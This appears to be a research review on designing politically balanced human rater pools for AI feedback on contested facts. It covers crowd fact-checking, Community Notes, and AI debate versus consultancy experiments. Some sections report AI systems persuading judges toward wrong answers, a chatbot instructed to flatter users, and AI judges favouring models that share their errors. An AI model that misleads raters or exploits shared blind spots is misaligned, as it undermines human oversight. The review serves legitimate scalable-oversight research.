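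Agreement can also rise because raters become more careful, even if they remain just as partisan. Suppose the variance among individual raters' scores for the same article is twice the variance of true scores across articles. The average scores of two groups of 18 people with identical politics would then correlate at only 0.90. If research halved the variance among raters, the correlation would rise to about 0.95 without any change in partisanship. Some of the improvement that Resnick and colleagues found may have come from this reduction in noise.

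### How many raters equal a journalist?

To measure accuracy, the team set aside the ratings of one of its four journalists and checked how well another journalist's ratings, or the average of two or three others', matched them. It then calculated how many crowd raters' scores it had to average to match the set-aside ratings equally well.

Three journalists are a better benchmark than one, but not by much. Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, report that four journalists who rated the 207 Facebook articles had an average correlation of 0.67 with one another. If every pair agrees equally well, the average of n journalists should correlate with another journalist at

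0.67 × √n / √(1 + 0.67 × (n − 1))

This gives 0.67 for one journalist, 0.73 for two and 0.76 for three. Even an unlimited number of journalists would reach only 0.82, because the set-aside journalist also makes errors.

Resnick and colleagues estimated that it took 7.69 crowd raters who did no research to match one journalist. In the first version of their paper, they reported that crowds without research did better than one journalist but not as well as the average of two. When raters did their own searches, a panel of 16 or more did better than three journalists. Reviewing links did not improve the match with journalists as much as searching did.

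The results suggest that searching for evidence corrected some of the mistakes that raters shared, at least as the journalists judged them. Adding raters could not have corrected these mistakes, because a larger panel reduces only rater noise.

Liberal raters matched the journalists better than conservative raters did, so it would take fewer liberals to equal a journalist. Allen and colleagues found a similar difference between Democrats and Republicans when they compared both with three professional fact-checkers on the 207 Facebook articles. Using only Democrats roughly halved the number of raters needed to agree with the fact-checkers as closely as the fact-checkers agreed with one another. But a panel of 26 Democrats was not significantly better than a politically balanced panel of the same size. In both studies, the left-leaning raters could have matched the professionals better because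 they were more accurate or because they shared the professionals' political lean.

On the 109 political articles in the Facebook set, research narrowed the partisan gap but did not improve the raters' match with the journalists. Liberals and conservatives may have converged partly on the same mistakes. But the journalists' ratings are also a less reliable standard for political articles. Allen and colleagues' fact-checkers had an average correlation of 0.56 with one another on these articles, compared with 0.69 on the other 98. If professionals disagree about the right answer, an improvement in the crowd's judgment is harder to detect.

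### Own searches and shared links

Reviewing links brought liberals' and conservatives' ratings slightly closer together overall, while searching produced panels whose ratings better matched the journalists'. This is probably because people who see the same links make the same mistakes.

Raters who search for themselves find different pages, so some find good evidence and others are misled. This makes individual ratings noisy, but many of the errors cancel out in the average. When everyone reviews the same few links, ratings vary less and the two parties have less to disagree about. But if those links are misleading, both parties err in the same direction, and adding more raters doesn't correct the error.

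These invented figures show how this could work. Suppose that when raters search, individual differences account for a squared error of 2.0 and shared mistakes add 0.2, while the figures are 1.0 and 0.4 when they review links. A larger panel reduces only the error from individual differences.

| Raters in the panel | Squared error, own search | Squared error, shared links |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.20 | 1.40 |
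| 5 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 16 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| 54 | 0.24 | 0.42 |

With these figures, shared links are better for panels of fewer than five raters, and separate searches are better for larger panels. The actual crossover would depend on the question and the links, but the result for 16 searchers may not apply when a developer collects only one or two ratings per answer.

### Dropout, pay and cost

More people dropped out of the search condition than out of the others, which makes the benefit of searching harder to measure. Suppose half the raters are careful and right 70% of the time, and the other half are careless and right 50% of the time. Together they are right 60% of the time. If half the careless raters quit when they have to search, accuracy among the rest rises to 63%, even if nobody learns anything from searching.

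This might not be a problem for a developer, because a task that drives away careless raters still produces better ratings. But the improvement would then come partly from selecting different people, so a developer could not expect the same result from requiring its existing raters to search. Dropout could also make a politically balanced pool uneven, though Resnick and colleagues guarded against this by collecting fixed numbers from each group.

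Resnick and colleagues also doubled the pay for the search task. The extra pay did not depend on being right, unlike the accuracy payments that reduce partisan answers. Still, better-paid raters may have worked harder, and the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of that effort from the effect of the evidence they found.

The higher pay also affects whether searching is worth the cost. Resnick and colleagues' cost comparison treated 11 raters without research as equivalent to one journalist, but their results table gives 7.69, which makes the panel without research 30% cheaper. If a rating with a search costs twice as much as one without, searching is the cheaper way to match one journalist only if it takes fewer than 3.8 raters who search. Using 11 would put that threshold at 5.5.

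Searching therefore looks less attractive for a developer who wants only the accuracy of one journalist. It still has an advantage for a developer who wants to match two or three, because adding raters who do no research may never achieve that accuracy.

### Reconciling the search experiments

These results seem to conflict with those of Aslett and colleagues, who found that searching made people more likely to believe false articles. Different articles alone do not explain the conflict. The second set in Resnick and colleagues' experiment matches the articles in Aslett's early studies in dates and selection method, so many of the articles are probably the same.

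One difference is what the two teams measured. Aslett and colleagues counted how many people called a false article true. Resnick and colleagues measured how closely the average ratings of many articles correlated with the journalists' ratings, which depends on whether the more misleading articles scored worse than the others. If searching made every article seem more credible by the same amount, belief in false articles would rise, but the correlation would not change.

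Something like this happened in the two studies in which Aslett and colleagues compared people who searched with people who did not. The searchers were more likely to believe false articles, but their discernment was no lower, so a panel of them could separate true articles from false ones at least as well as a panel of people who had not searched.

A panel can also give the right verdict when many of its members are wrong. If searching raises the share of members who believe a false article from 30% to 37%, a majority vote still rejects it. But if a developer trains on individual ratings, each extra mistake would make the false answer look a little better.

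The order of searching and rating may also matter. In the study by Resnick and colleagues, the raters who searched looked for evidence before rating the article. Discernment fell in the three Aslett studies in which people gave a verdict before searching. This suggests that raters should search before giving an answer, though neither team randomly varied the order.

Searching did not bring liberals and conservatives closer together on the second set of articles, so the results there are less contradictory than they first appear. The clearest gains in agreement came from the Facebook set. The team behind another crowd study says that many of those articles were months or years old when Allen and colleagues used them, and that their accuracy was well established.

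A general rise in belief would largely cancel out when raters compare two AI answers, because it would help both. But it might not help both equally. Searching did little to raise belief in true mainstream articles that people had already rated, so it could narrow the gap in belief between an unfamiliar falsehood and a familiar truth that raters already accepted.

### Other crowds and other articles

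Some crowds do well with very little research. Allen and colleagues recruited 1,128 Americans to rate articles from the Facebook set based on the headline and opening sentence, while three professional fact-checkers researched each article for up to 30 minutes. When raters also saw the publisher, the average rating of 22 people from a politically balanced crowd correlated at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average rating. The fact-checkers' ratings correlated at 0.62 with one another.

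This comparison favors the crowd, because the average of three fact-checkers is less noisy than one fact-checker's ratings and therefore easier to match. A fourth fact-checker should correlate at about 0.72 with the average of the other three, by the formula used above for the journalists. The crowd did well but probably did not outperform a professional.

Crowds were also more accurate when the fact-checkers agreed with each other, which is when crowds are least needed. Given one true article and one that was not, a crowd of 26 raters who saw the publisher would rate the true one higher 86% of the time. Across crowds with and without the publisher's name, this figure was 90 to 92% when the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74 to 78% when they disagreed. Each rating took about 36 seconds, so ten ratings cost about $0.90 per article.

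*Moderating with the Mob* (Godel, Sanderson and colleagues, 2021) reported worse results. The team, which included all six researchers behind the Aslett experiments, had ordinary people and professional fact-checkers judge 135 popular articles from low-quality websites within 72 hours of publication. When the team combined the crowd's answers using simple rules, such as taking the most common answer, random and politically balanced crowds matched the fact-checkers' verdict less than 63% of the time. A single fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time.

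Crowds made up only of people who knew a lot about politics reached 64%. With machine learning to combine the ratings, the best crowds reached 68%, close to the fact-checkers' 69.4% on the articles used for that test.

The team suggested three reasons why its crowds did worse than those of Allen and colleagues (*A Modest Ox*, Tech Policy Press, 2021). The articles its crowds rated all came from low-quality sites, they were new, and raters judged the full article rather than the headline and opening sentence. The last difference suggests that more research time may not improve ratings, because reading more of a misleading article gives people more information but not necessarily better information. Neither team tested these explanations against each other, so it is unclear how much each mattered.

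These crowds might share biases other than party loyalty. Soprano's thesis, *In Crowd Veritas* (2023), reports several large crowdsourcing studies in which non-experts often agreed with experts about whether statements were true. In studies that followed workers over time, their judgments also improved with experience. But in the study of cognitive biases, workers generally rated statements as truer than experts did, and overconfidence and feelings about the speaker or topic could affect their ratings. Recruiting equal numbers from each party would not cancel out a general tendency to rate statements as too true.

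### Ratings on Community Notes

Community Notes, the user-written notes on X, provide evidence from outside paid experiments. Volunteers choose which notes to rate and how much research to do. Partisanship plays a large part in their ratings. They tend to rate notes by people on their own side as helpful and notes by opponents as unhelpful, according to earlier research cited in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026).

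X originally displayed a note if at least 84% of its raters marked it helpful. On 28 February 2022, it replaced this rule with a bridging algorithm, which favors notes that people who usually disagree both find helpful. The algorithm predicts each rating as

rating = average level + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

The algorithm estimates every term from past ratings, without using anyone's stated politics. The last term captures the disagreement between camps, and only the note's helpfulness determines whether the algorithm displays the note.

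In a simplified example, the average level is 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Left-leaning raters give a note 0.95 and right-leaning raters give it 0.05. If 90% of the raters lean left, the note averages 0.86 and would pass the old rule. But the bridging algorithm attributes most of the note's support to the raters' positions and gives it a helpfulness of 0.1, below the 0.40 needed to pass. A note that both sides rate 0.85 gets a helpfulness of 0.45 and passes.

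Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the change. The division in contributors' ratings of one another fell from 0.74 to 0.65, on a scale where 1 means a perfect split into two opposing groups. But the share of negative interactions rose from 32% to 39%.

Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period to check whether the notes had improved. The later notes scored higher on average (28.8 versus 15.5), but the difference was not statistically significant. The study also cannot prove that the algorithm caused the changes, because X and its users changed in other ways over the same months. But the same pattern appeared among contributors who were active in both periods, so new users cannot be the whole explanation.

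Bertani and colleagues suggest that incentives may have contributed to the increase in negative ratings. New contributors must show that their ratings agree with the eventual consensus before they can write notes. They may need to find only one obvious flaw to mark a note unhelpful, but they usually have to check that its sources support it before marking it helpful. If paid raters could also get approval more easily by rejecting answers than by verifying them, they might spend research time looking for flaws and become too suspicious of correct answers.

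Sources seem to influence raters on both sides. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) cites a study in which notes with a link to an outside source had 2.33 times the odds of being judged helpful. Notes that linked to highly biased sources, left or right, did worse. These are correlations, and people who include links may also write better notes.

*Community Notes* (2025) describes early evidence that notes rated helpful tend to be accurate in at least some domains, but the algorithm cannot correct a post if nobody writes a note about it. It also leaves many notes undecided. Bertani and colleagues cite figures showing that X displayed a note on only about 13% of the posts that had any, on average 26 hours after the post. In a simulation described in *Two Fault Lines*, the algorithm suppressed a substantial share of helpful notes, and small coordinated groups could influence which notes appeared.

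## What changes when an AI system supplies the research?

People who research a political topic with a chatbot learn about as much as people who use a search engine, and they finish slightly sooner. But raters who rely on an AI system's research can pick up its mistakes. In one experiment, people changed about half of their correct judgments to wrong ones after an AI system argued for the wrong answer. When two AI systems argued opposing positions, people on both sides of the issue became more accurate.

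Raters may use a chatbot to do their research even if the developer doesn't want them to. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) lists the wide availability of language models as one of the new problems for studies that collect written answers from crowd workers.

### Chatbots against search engines

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of AI, directly compared research using AI with research using a search engine. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports the trials, which involved 2,858 people in the UK. In the first trial, 1,147 people rated their agreement with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of these topics, using either a search engine or GPT-4o, Claude 3.5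 or Mistral, and rated the statements again. The two topics they did not research showed how much their ratings would have changed without research.

Research raised agreement with true statements relative to false ones by a modest 0.26 in log-odds. The estimated difference between chatbots and search engines was 0.02, with a plausible range of −0.09 to 0.13. The trial therefore found no sign that either was better, but it could have missed a difference as large as half the average gain from research.

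People using a chatbot spent an average of 17.9 minutes on their two topics, while people using a search engine spent 19.8. The saving is small, about a minute per topic, but it would matter to a developer paying for thousands of ratings.

The second trial, with 1,711 people, tested whether a biased chatbot would do more harm. One version of GPT-4o was told to flatter users and support what they already believed. Another was told to persuade them of an assigned position using only accurate information. Neither version affected people's knowledge differently from ordinary GPT-4o. This is reassuring about flattery but less so about persuasion, because the persuasive version argued for opinions, such as harsher prison sentences, and was not told to defend false claims.

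The answer key has some errors. It marks as true the claim that renewables provide 50% of UK energy, although they provide about half of the country's electricity and a much smaller share of its energy. It marks as false the claim that some scientists have said lockdowns had little effect on death rates, although some have. A participant who researched carefully could lose marks on both. These errors affect the chatbot and search groups alike, so they have little effect on the comparison between the groups.

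The chatbots were also older models, and Luettgau and colleagues note that newer ones can usually search the web. Search engines now often put an AI summary above their results, so the choice between a chatbot and a search engine is less clear than it was.

### The shift towards progressive opinions

After researching a topic, people also agreed more with progressive statements about it and less with conservative ones, by 0.23 in log-odds. The shift was about the same with a chatbot as with a search engine.

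A left-leaning chatbot therefore can't be the whole explanation. Chatbots and search engines may have led people to similar material, since chatbots are trained on much of the text that search engines find. That material may lean left, or the evidence on these topics may favor progressive policies. The trial does not distinguish between these explanations.

The shift also doesn't show that people became more accurate. The statements were mostly about values, such as whether prisons should punish offenders or rehabilitate them, and someone can learn the correct reoffending rate and still hold either view.

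It is also unclear which participants moved. About 48% supported Labour, the Liberal Democrats or the Greens, and 23% supported the Conservatives or Reform UK. If everyone in these two groups moved one point further towards their own side and nobody else moved, the two sides would be two points further apart. The average would still shift about a quarter of a point to the left, because the left-leaning group is larger. The same average shift could come from everyone moving a quarter of a point left, which would leave the gap unchanged.

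Luettgau and colleagues found no effect on what they call extremism, but they counted only people who crossed the middle of the scale. They would not have counted someone who went from mild to strong support for harsher sentences.

The shift is a reason to collect factual ratings separately from approval ratings in human feedback. Raters who research immigration to check a figure may also change which policies they prefer. If they were asked only which answer is better, the reward model would learn from the changes in both their factual beliefs and their policy preferences.

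### Debate and consultancy step by step

A chatbot usually gives a rater one account of the evidence. Researchers who study how people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do have tested an alternative called debate, in which two AI systems argue against each other. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer.

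They used 121 claims about COVID-19 that experts had checked against scientific papers. Each session had four steps:

1. A human judge reads a claim, decides whether it is true or false, and gives a confidence score from 0 to 100.
2. In a debate, one AI system argues that the claim is true and another argues that it is false. In consultancy, a single AI system argues for a side picked at random, so it is wrong about half the time.
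3. The argument runs for three rounds, and the judge can ask questions along the way.
4. The judge decides again, gives a new confidence score and explains the decision in writing.

GPT-4o played all the debaters and consultants, and had relevant sources to cite. Proponents of debate hope that a false case is harder to defend when an opponent is looking for its flaws. Mercier and Sperber's theory of reasoning suggests the same.

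### Judges with opposing views on COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues screened 650 people and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views on COVID-19 and half were skeptical of them. The judges completed 448 debates and 448 consultancy sessions, each lasting about 11 minutes.

| Share of correct judgments | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
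| Mainstream judges | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical judges | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups, so the difference between them stayed at about 2 points. It did not make skeptical judges hold more firmly to their views.

However, there was little difference in accuracy to reduce, because the two groups were almost equally good at judging these particular claims, even though they disagreed about the pandemic in general. Claims that one group nearly always judged correctly and the other incorrectly would be a harder test. Even with similar accuracy, the groups may have been wrong about different claims and so still disagreed.

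The paper's headline improvement of 15.2 points for mainstream judges is the difference between their accuracy after debate (71.1%) and after consultancy (55.9%). Debate raised their accuracy by 6.9 points, and most of the rest of the difference comes from consultancy lowering it by 7.5. Skeptical judges were 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, a difference that could be due to chance.

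Consultancy also shows that the extra minutes did not cause the improvement. It followed a similar three-round format and gave judges new material to consider, yet mainstream judges got worse. How research time is used seems to matter more than how long it lasts, at least at this length.

### A wrong consultant

Consultancy had large effects in both directions that the overall figures don't show. The outcome depended on whether the judge and the consultant were right to begin with.

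| Judge's first answer | Consultant's position | Sessions | Judge right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 89.6% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 74.7% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 18.9% |

A consultant arguing for the wrong answer persuaded judges to abandon the right one in about half the sessions. Mainstream judges kept their right answer 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for skeptical judges. Perhaps people who doubt official accounts are also slower to accept a confident AI system's claims, but the experiment did not test this.

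Rahman and colleagues write that a consultant's disagreement often made judges resist. Their figures suggest the opposite, because judges changed their answers far more often when the consultant disagreed than when it agreed. The last row is more worrying for partisan bias. When the judge and the consultant shared a mistake, the judge still held it at the end of four in five sessions.

Real chatbots do not pick a side at random, so these results make consultancy look worse than it would be with a reliable assistant. Judges started at 61.4% accuracy. By a rough estimate from the table, a consultant that was always right would raise that to about 84%, and one that was always wrong would lower it to about 38%. Consultancy would therefore match debate's 70.1% if the consultant were right about 70% of the time, and exceed it if the consultant were right more often.

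A developer whose assistant is right nine times out of ten might therefore get more accurate ratings from consultancy. But raters from both parties would tend to accept the assistant's mistakes, as they might with misleading shared links. Debate is more useful when nobody knows how far to trust the assistant, which is probably the case for many political questions.

### Debates about science and technology

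A second experiment used unfamiliar topics, where people have less reason to defend a view. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues had 507 people judge questions on ten scientific and technological topics, such as supersonic aircraft and "mirror life". Each person took part in only one session. The team balanced each group so that about half started with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one. Claude Opus 4.5 played the debaters and consultants.

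| Method | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate, then a simple vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains from debate and from both kinds of voting were statistically significant, but the small fall under consultancy was not. However, the debate group started ten points lower, below the 50% expected from guessing, so it had more room to improve. After the sessions, it was 8.8 points ahead of the consultancy group, and a rough calculation suggests that this difference could easily be due to chance.

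The voting figures come from combining the answers of people who had read debates, not from separate experiments. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% in groups that talked the question over for three to ten minutes after reading the debate.

No party or group of friends depends on the false belief that supersonic airliners never existed. The experiment therefore shows that debate can correct ignorance, but it provides little evidence about identity-protective cognition. The COVID-19 experiment comes closer to testing that, though its two groups were not political parties.

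Debate also seems to help only when it is a real exchange. In a Google DeepMind experiment, raters who saw two opposing AI-written cases side by side, but could not question either, were no more accurate than raters who had no help.

### AI judges with human personas

If debate works, developers might save money by having an AI system judge it. Rahman and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o, giving each copy a persona based on their human participants, including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters knew the persona and 77.3% when they didn't. GPT-4o without a persona was right 69.8% of the time, about the same as the human judges.

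The personas made GPT-4o more accurate, but it did not imitate the human judges well. After debates, persona judges gave the same answer as the human judges 66.1% of the time, while two unrelated judges with the same accuracies would agree on about 61% of the claims. GPT-4o without a persona matched the humans slightly more often, at 67.9%. After consultancy, personas raised agreement with the humans from 52.2% to 64.7%.

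A model playing a persona can also be harder to persuade than a real person with the same belief. Carro and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false general belief about each topic and answer from that perspective, but also to revise it for good reasons. The model answered 13.1% of the questions correctly before the debates and 8.1% afterwards, though this may show only which instruction it followed. Either way, a simulated skeptic's answers are poor evidence of whether an argument would persuade a real skeptic.

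AI judges with no assigned beliefs gave mixed results. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Most other judges' accuracy did not change significantly. The stronger models already answered most questions correctly without debate, which left little room for improvement. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) warns that an AI judge may not reproduce human judgment on subjective questions, where the judge's prior beliefs matter most.

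### AI evidence and AI verdicts

Debates take too long for most rating tasks. It is simpler to give raters an AI assistant that looks up the facts, and the DeepMind experiment shows that what the assistant displays makes a large difference. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), paid raters checked single sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's chatbot. This is very close to the work of giving human feedback, although the sentences were not chosen for being political.

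The assistant searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict with a confidence score. On its own, it judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, while individual raters without help were right 75.1% of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the assistant was least confident, its accuracy fell to 60.5%, compared with 71.3% for a majority vote of the raters. The team therefore focused on whether the assistant could help people judge these sentences.

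Raters did best when they saw only the search results and selected quotations. Their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% when the assistant's hidden verdict was right, and did not measurably fall when the verdict was wrong. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the verdict was right but made raters significantly less accurate than unassisted ones when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

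These benefits did not last. When the team returned to the same pool of raters after more practice, unassisted accuracy across all the sentences had risen to 82.7%. The quotations no longer helped with the hard sentences, and the full display with verdict and confidence score now lowered accuracy. Raters in this last wave took about 4.6 minutes per sentence, compared with 2.4 in the first, so some of their improvement may have come from taking more time, though the team did not vary time separately.

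An AI summary can do similar damage in an ordinary search. For *Can You Tell Me?*, researchers asked 261 people to look up one of three health questions, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. Some saw plain search results, while others saw the same kind of page with a wrong AI-written answer at the top.

| Search page | Opened at least one result | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain results | 85.2% | 65.9% |
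| Wrong AI summary | 64.2% | 43.2% |
| Wrong AI summary and a coaching chatbot | 42.4% | 52.2% |

The coaching chatbot taught lateral reading and refused to give answers. People spent about three minutes with it on average, and then fewer than half of them opened a search result, so the coaching seems to have taken the place of checking sources. Their accuracy was between that of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from that of people who had plain search results.

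People in all three groups also preferred positive answers. When they first clicked on a result that gave only a "yes" or only a "no", they chose a "yes" 97% of the time. There were about twice as many "yes" results, which explains part of this preference but not most of it. A rater checking whether an AI answer is true could make the same error, and it could favor any party.

### Checking one AI system with another

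A rater who doubts an AI answer may ask a second AI system about it. This helps only if the two systems make different mistakes, and they often make the same ones.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues had nine AI judges mark other models' answers to difficult exam questions without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers controlled for those models' accuracy. One Qwen model judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71% of the time and a Llama model 67%. But the Llama model did better on a multiple-choice version of the test that was marked with an answer key, scoring 51% to the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

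*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how a model judging another model's answers marks a wrong answer as right when it would make the same mistake. Suppose an AI system gives a rater 100 false answers, and a second model checks them. The second model would approve 10 if it shares 10% of the errors, and 50 if it shares half. Each approved answer would then appear to the rater to have independent support.

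Better models may not solve this. Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes grew more alike as the models became more capable. The models they tested are now old, but *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) still found shared errors, even between two different kinds of AI judge and in each company's more powerful versions.

Letting several AI systems discuss a question does not help much if they are copies of one another. Carro and colleagues set up panels of seven judges, all copies of Claude Sonnet 4, and instructed some to hold true general beliefs and others false ones. Judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time but adopted the right answer only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models with different personas, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. It is unclear whether the models or the personas caused the improvement.

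### Which AI answers people check

Raters can catch an assistant's mistakes only if they check its answers. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a survey in which 94.7% of respondents said they sometimes verified chatbot answers. Only 14 respondents said they always did, and 39 said they never did.

People's behavior can differ from what they report. For *The Decision to Verify* (2026), Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne gave 199 people a chatbot that answered six factual questions, three of them wrongly, and recorded the pages participants visited. Of the 199, 82 consulted a non-AI website for all six questions, and 63 never consulted one.

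Whether people checked an answer depended mainly on the person. Those who trusted chatbots checked less, and people were no more likely to check a wrong answer than a right one. They also agreed more with wrong answers when the chatbot had a warm, friendly style. People who consulted other AI tools were more accurate when the first chatbot had been right, but not significantly more accurate when it had been wrong. Errors shared across AI tools would produce this pattern, though ordinary websites did not clearly help with the wrong answers either.

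Some evidence suggests that people accept AI answers more readily when they already agree with them. *What's the Difference?* (2026) describes an experiment in which mental-health professionals and students made a preliminary diagnosis and then saw an AI recommendation. They trusted the recommendation more, and were more likely to accept it, when it matched their own diagnosis. This resembles the behavior of the judges who stayed wrong when a consultant agreed with them. The diagnosis was not political, and none of these studies varied whether an AI answer suited a person's party.

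If partisans do check selectively, the effect could be large even when the checking itself is fair. Suppose raters check 80% of the AI answers that go against their party and 20% of those that suit it, and that checking exposes every false answer. They would then accept 80% of the false answers that suit their party and 20% of the false answers that go against it, a concordance effect of 60 points. More time would help only if these raters spent it checking answers that suit their party.

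## How should a rater pool for contested factual questions be set up?

For contested factual questions, the evidence favors a politically balanced pool of raters who search separately before they rate, with known-answer items mixed in as a check. Nobody has tested the full combination. Each part has drawbacks, and some parts interfere with others.

### Which items deserve research time

Raters' research time is best spent on factual claims they can check against a source outside the dispute, such as an official statistic. New rumors are better left to specialists or marked "can't tell".

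Collecting quick ratings first and researching only the items on which the parties disagree could save a developer money, but it would miss falsehoods that are popular in both parties, because they produce no gap in the ratings. The gap on a single item is also hard to measure. If individual ratings on a 7-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.8, and nine people from each party rate an answer, the gap between the party averages has a standard error of 0.85 points, so even a true gap of 1.6 points could easily go unnoticed. It makes more sense to measure the gap over a whole topic and to also research a random sample of items that look uncontroversial.

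### Searches, shared links and wording

Whether raters should search for their own evidence depends partly on how many of them judge each answer. Resnick and colleagues repeatedly resampled their articles to see how stable their results were. In 71.5% of the samples, a single rater matched a journalist slightly better with shared links than with a separate search. With panels of five, separate searches did better in 98.4% of the samples. A developer therefore has some reason to supply the evidence if it collects one rating per answer, but should let raters find their own if it collects five or more.

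Using raters who searched was also slightly cheaper. Matching one journalist took 3.40 of them at $1 each, or $3.40, compared with about $3.85 for raters who did no research and were paid $0.50 each.

Resnick and colleagues suspect that it would work best to have raters search and also look at links found by people with other politics, but they did not test this. A developer who tries it should probably have raters search first, because people who get a ready-made answer open fewer pages themselves.

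Raters also need guidance on what to search for. Suppose an AI answer blames a "migrant crime wave" for a rise in murders. Searching for that phrase tends to return pages that use it, while "homicide rate 2025 official statistics" is a query for the figure itself. Raters could get a short instruction to leave out the answer's own phrases, name the quantity, place and year, and search at least twice. Giving everyone the same neutral query would be simpler but would have the same drawback as shared links.

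### A first answer before research

Recording a rater's first answer shows whether research changed the rater's mind. It may also make the final answer worse, as the experiments by Bago and colleagues and by Aslett and colleagues suggest. But the judges in both debate experiments gave a first answer with a confidence score and still improved.

The safest solution is to get the "before" ratings from different people, chosen at random from the same pool. This takes more raters, because a developer can no longer compare each person's ratings before and after research, but it prevents the "before" ratings from influencing the final ones.

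### Pay for accuracy

A small bonus for correct answers makes people less partisan, and a developer can pay it on the known-answer items. Allen and colleagues chose to pay their raters a flat fee instead, reasoning that a crowd rewarded for agreeing with fact-checkers would be accused of liberal bias, as the fact-checkers are. That objection is weaker if the bonus depends on items, such as official counts, that neither party disputes once it has seen the source.

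The bonus should also reward raters for admitting they can't tell. Resnick and colleagues offered raters that option without any reward, and they chose it less than 3% of the time.

Paying raters for agreeing with one another is cheaper because it needs no answer key, but it encourages them to guess what the majority will say. Community Notes introduced something similar in September 2022, when it began scoring contributors on whether their ratings matched the eventual verdict on a note. In *Auditing the Auditors*, Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ratings from before and after the change. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and those who stayed on that side moved closer to the center. Controversial posts also attracted fewer notes than other posts.

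The team interprets this as strategic conformity. Other explanations are possible, because Bertani and colleagues found that the division between raters was already shrinking in March 2022, six months before the new scores. The notes also have no answer key, so we can't tell from the data whether minority raters became more accurate or just better at predicting the majority. Developers have good reason to avoid such a scheme, since they would have the same trouble interpreting their own data.

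### Who sets the reference answers

Both the bonus and the audit need reference answers, but professionals often disagree about them. The three fact-checkers in the study by Allen and colleagues gave the same verdict on only 49.3% of the articles and three different verdicts on 8.7%. A developer should limit known-answer items to those with unanimous verdicts or figures from an official source. These will be easier than the other items, so raters' scores on them will overstate their accuracy on the rest.

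People also have to accept whoever writes the answer key. In *Perceived legitimacy of layperson and expert content moderators*, Martel, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) asked 3,000 Americans about panels that might decide whether online content is harmfully misleading, and told them to suppose they disagreed with the panel's decision. Domain experts, such as health professionals for medical claims, scored 4.17 on a 7-point legitimacy scale. Fact-checkers scored about the same, journalists 0.45 points lower, and a computer algorithm 1.2 points lower.

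Republicans found experts less legitimate than Democrats did, but still preferred them to a basic panel of laypeople. Larger lay panels were about as acceptable as experts if their members had passed a test of news knowledge and discussed the content. The survey was about social media, and people may accept a panel that is inaccurate. Still, the results suggest that an answer key for questions about crime should come from criminologists rather than journalists, with the sources attached so that anyone can check them.

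### Political balance or skill

Suppose an AI answer deserves a 3 for accuracy on a 7-point scale. Raters from party A give it 2.6 on average. Raters from party B, whose politics it suits, give it 4.2. The group offsets are therefore −0.4 and +1.2. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1.8, the expected squared error of a panel's average is

(average offset)² + 1.8² / number of raters

For 18 raters, the noise term is 3.24 / 18 = 0.18.

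| Panel of 18 | Average offset | Error from offset | Error from noise | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from each party | +0.4 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Party A only | −0.4 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Party B only | +1.2 | 1.44 | 0.18 | 1.62 |
| Nine from each party, after research halves both offsets | +0.2 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

The balanced panel does no better here than party A alone. Balance removes the error completely only if the offsets are equal and opposite, such as −0.8 and +0.8. In this case, even an unlimited number of raters would leave an error of 0.16.

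Without research, the balanced panel would need 54 raters to get down to 0.22. At the rates Resnick and colleagues paid in their study, that would cost $27, compared with $18 for 18 raters who do research. But the example assumes that research halves both offsets. On political articles in that study, the raters' averages moved closer together but no closer to the journalists' ratings, so a developer would have to check whether the offsets shrink.

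Party B is still worth recruiting when party A alone does just as well, because nobody knows in advance which party is further off. If the offsets were reversed on the next answer, party A alone would have an error of 1.62, for an average of 0.98 over the two answers, while the balanced panel would have an error of 0.34 on both. A panel that was three-quarters party A would have no offset on the first answer but an offset of 0.8 on the second, twice that of the balanced panel.

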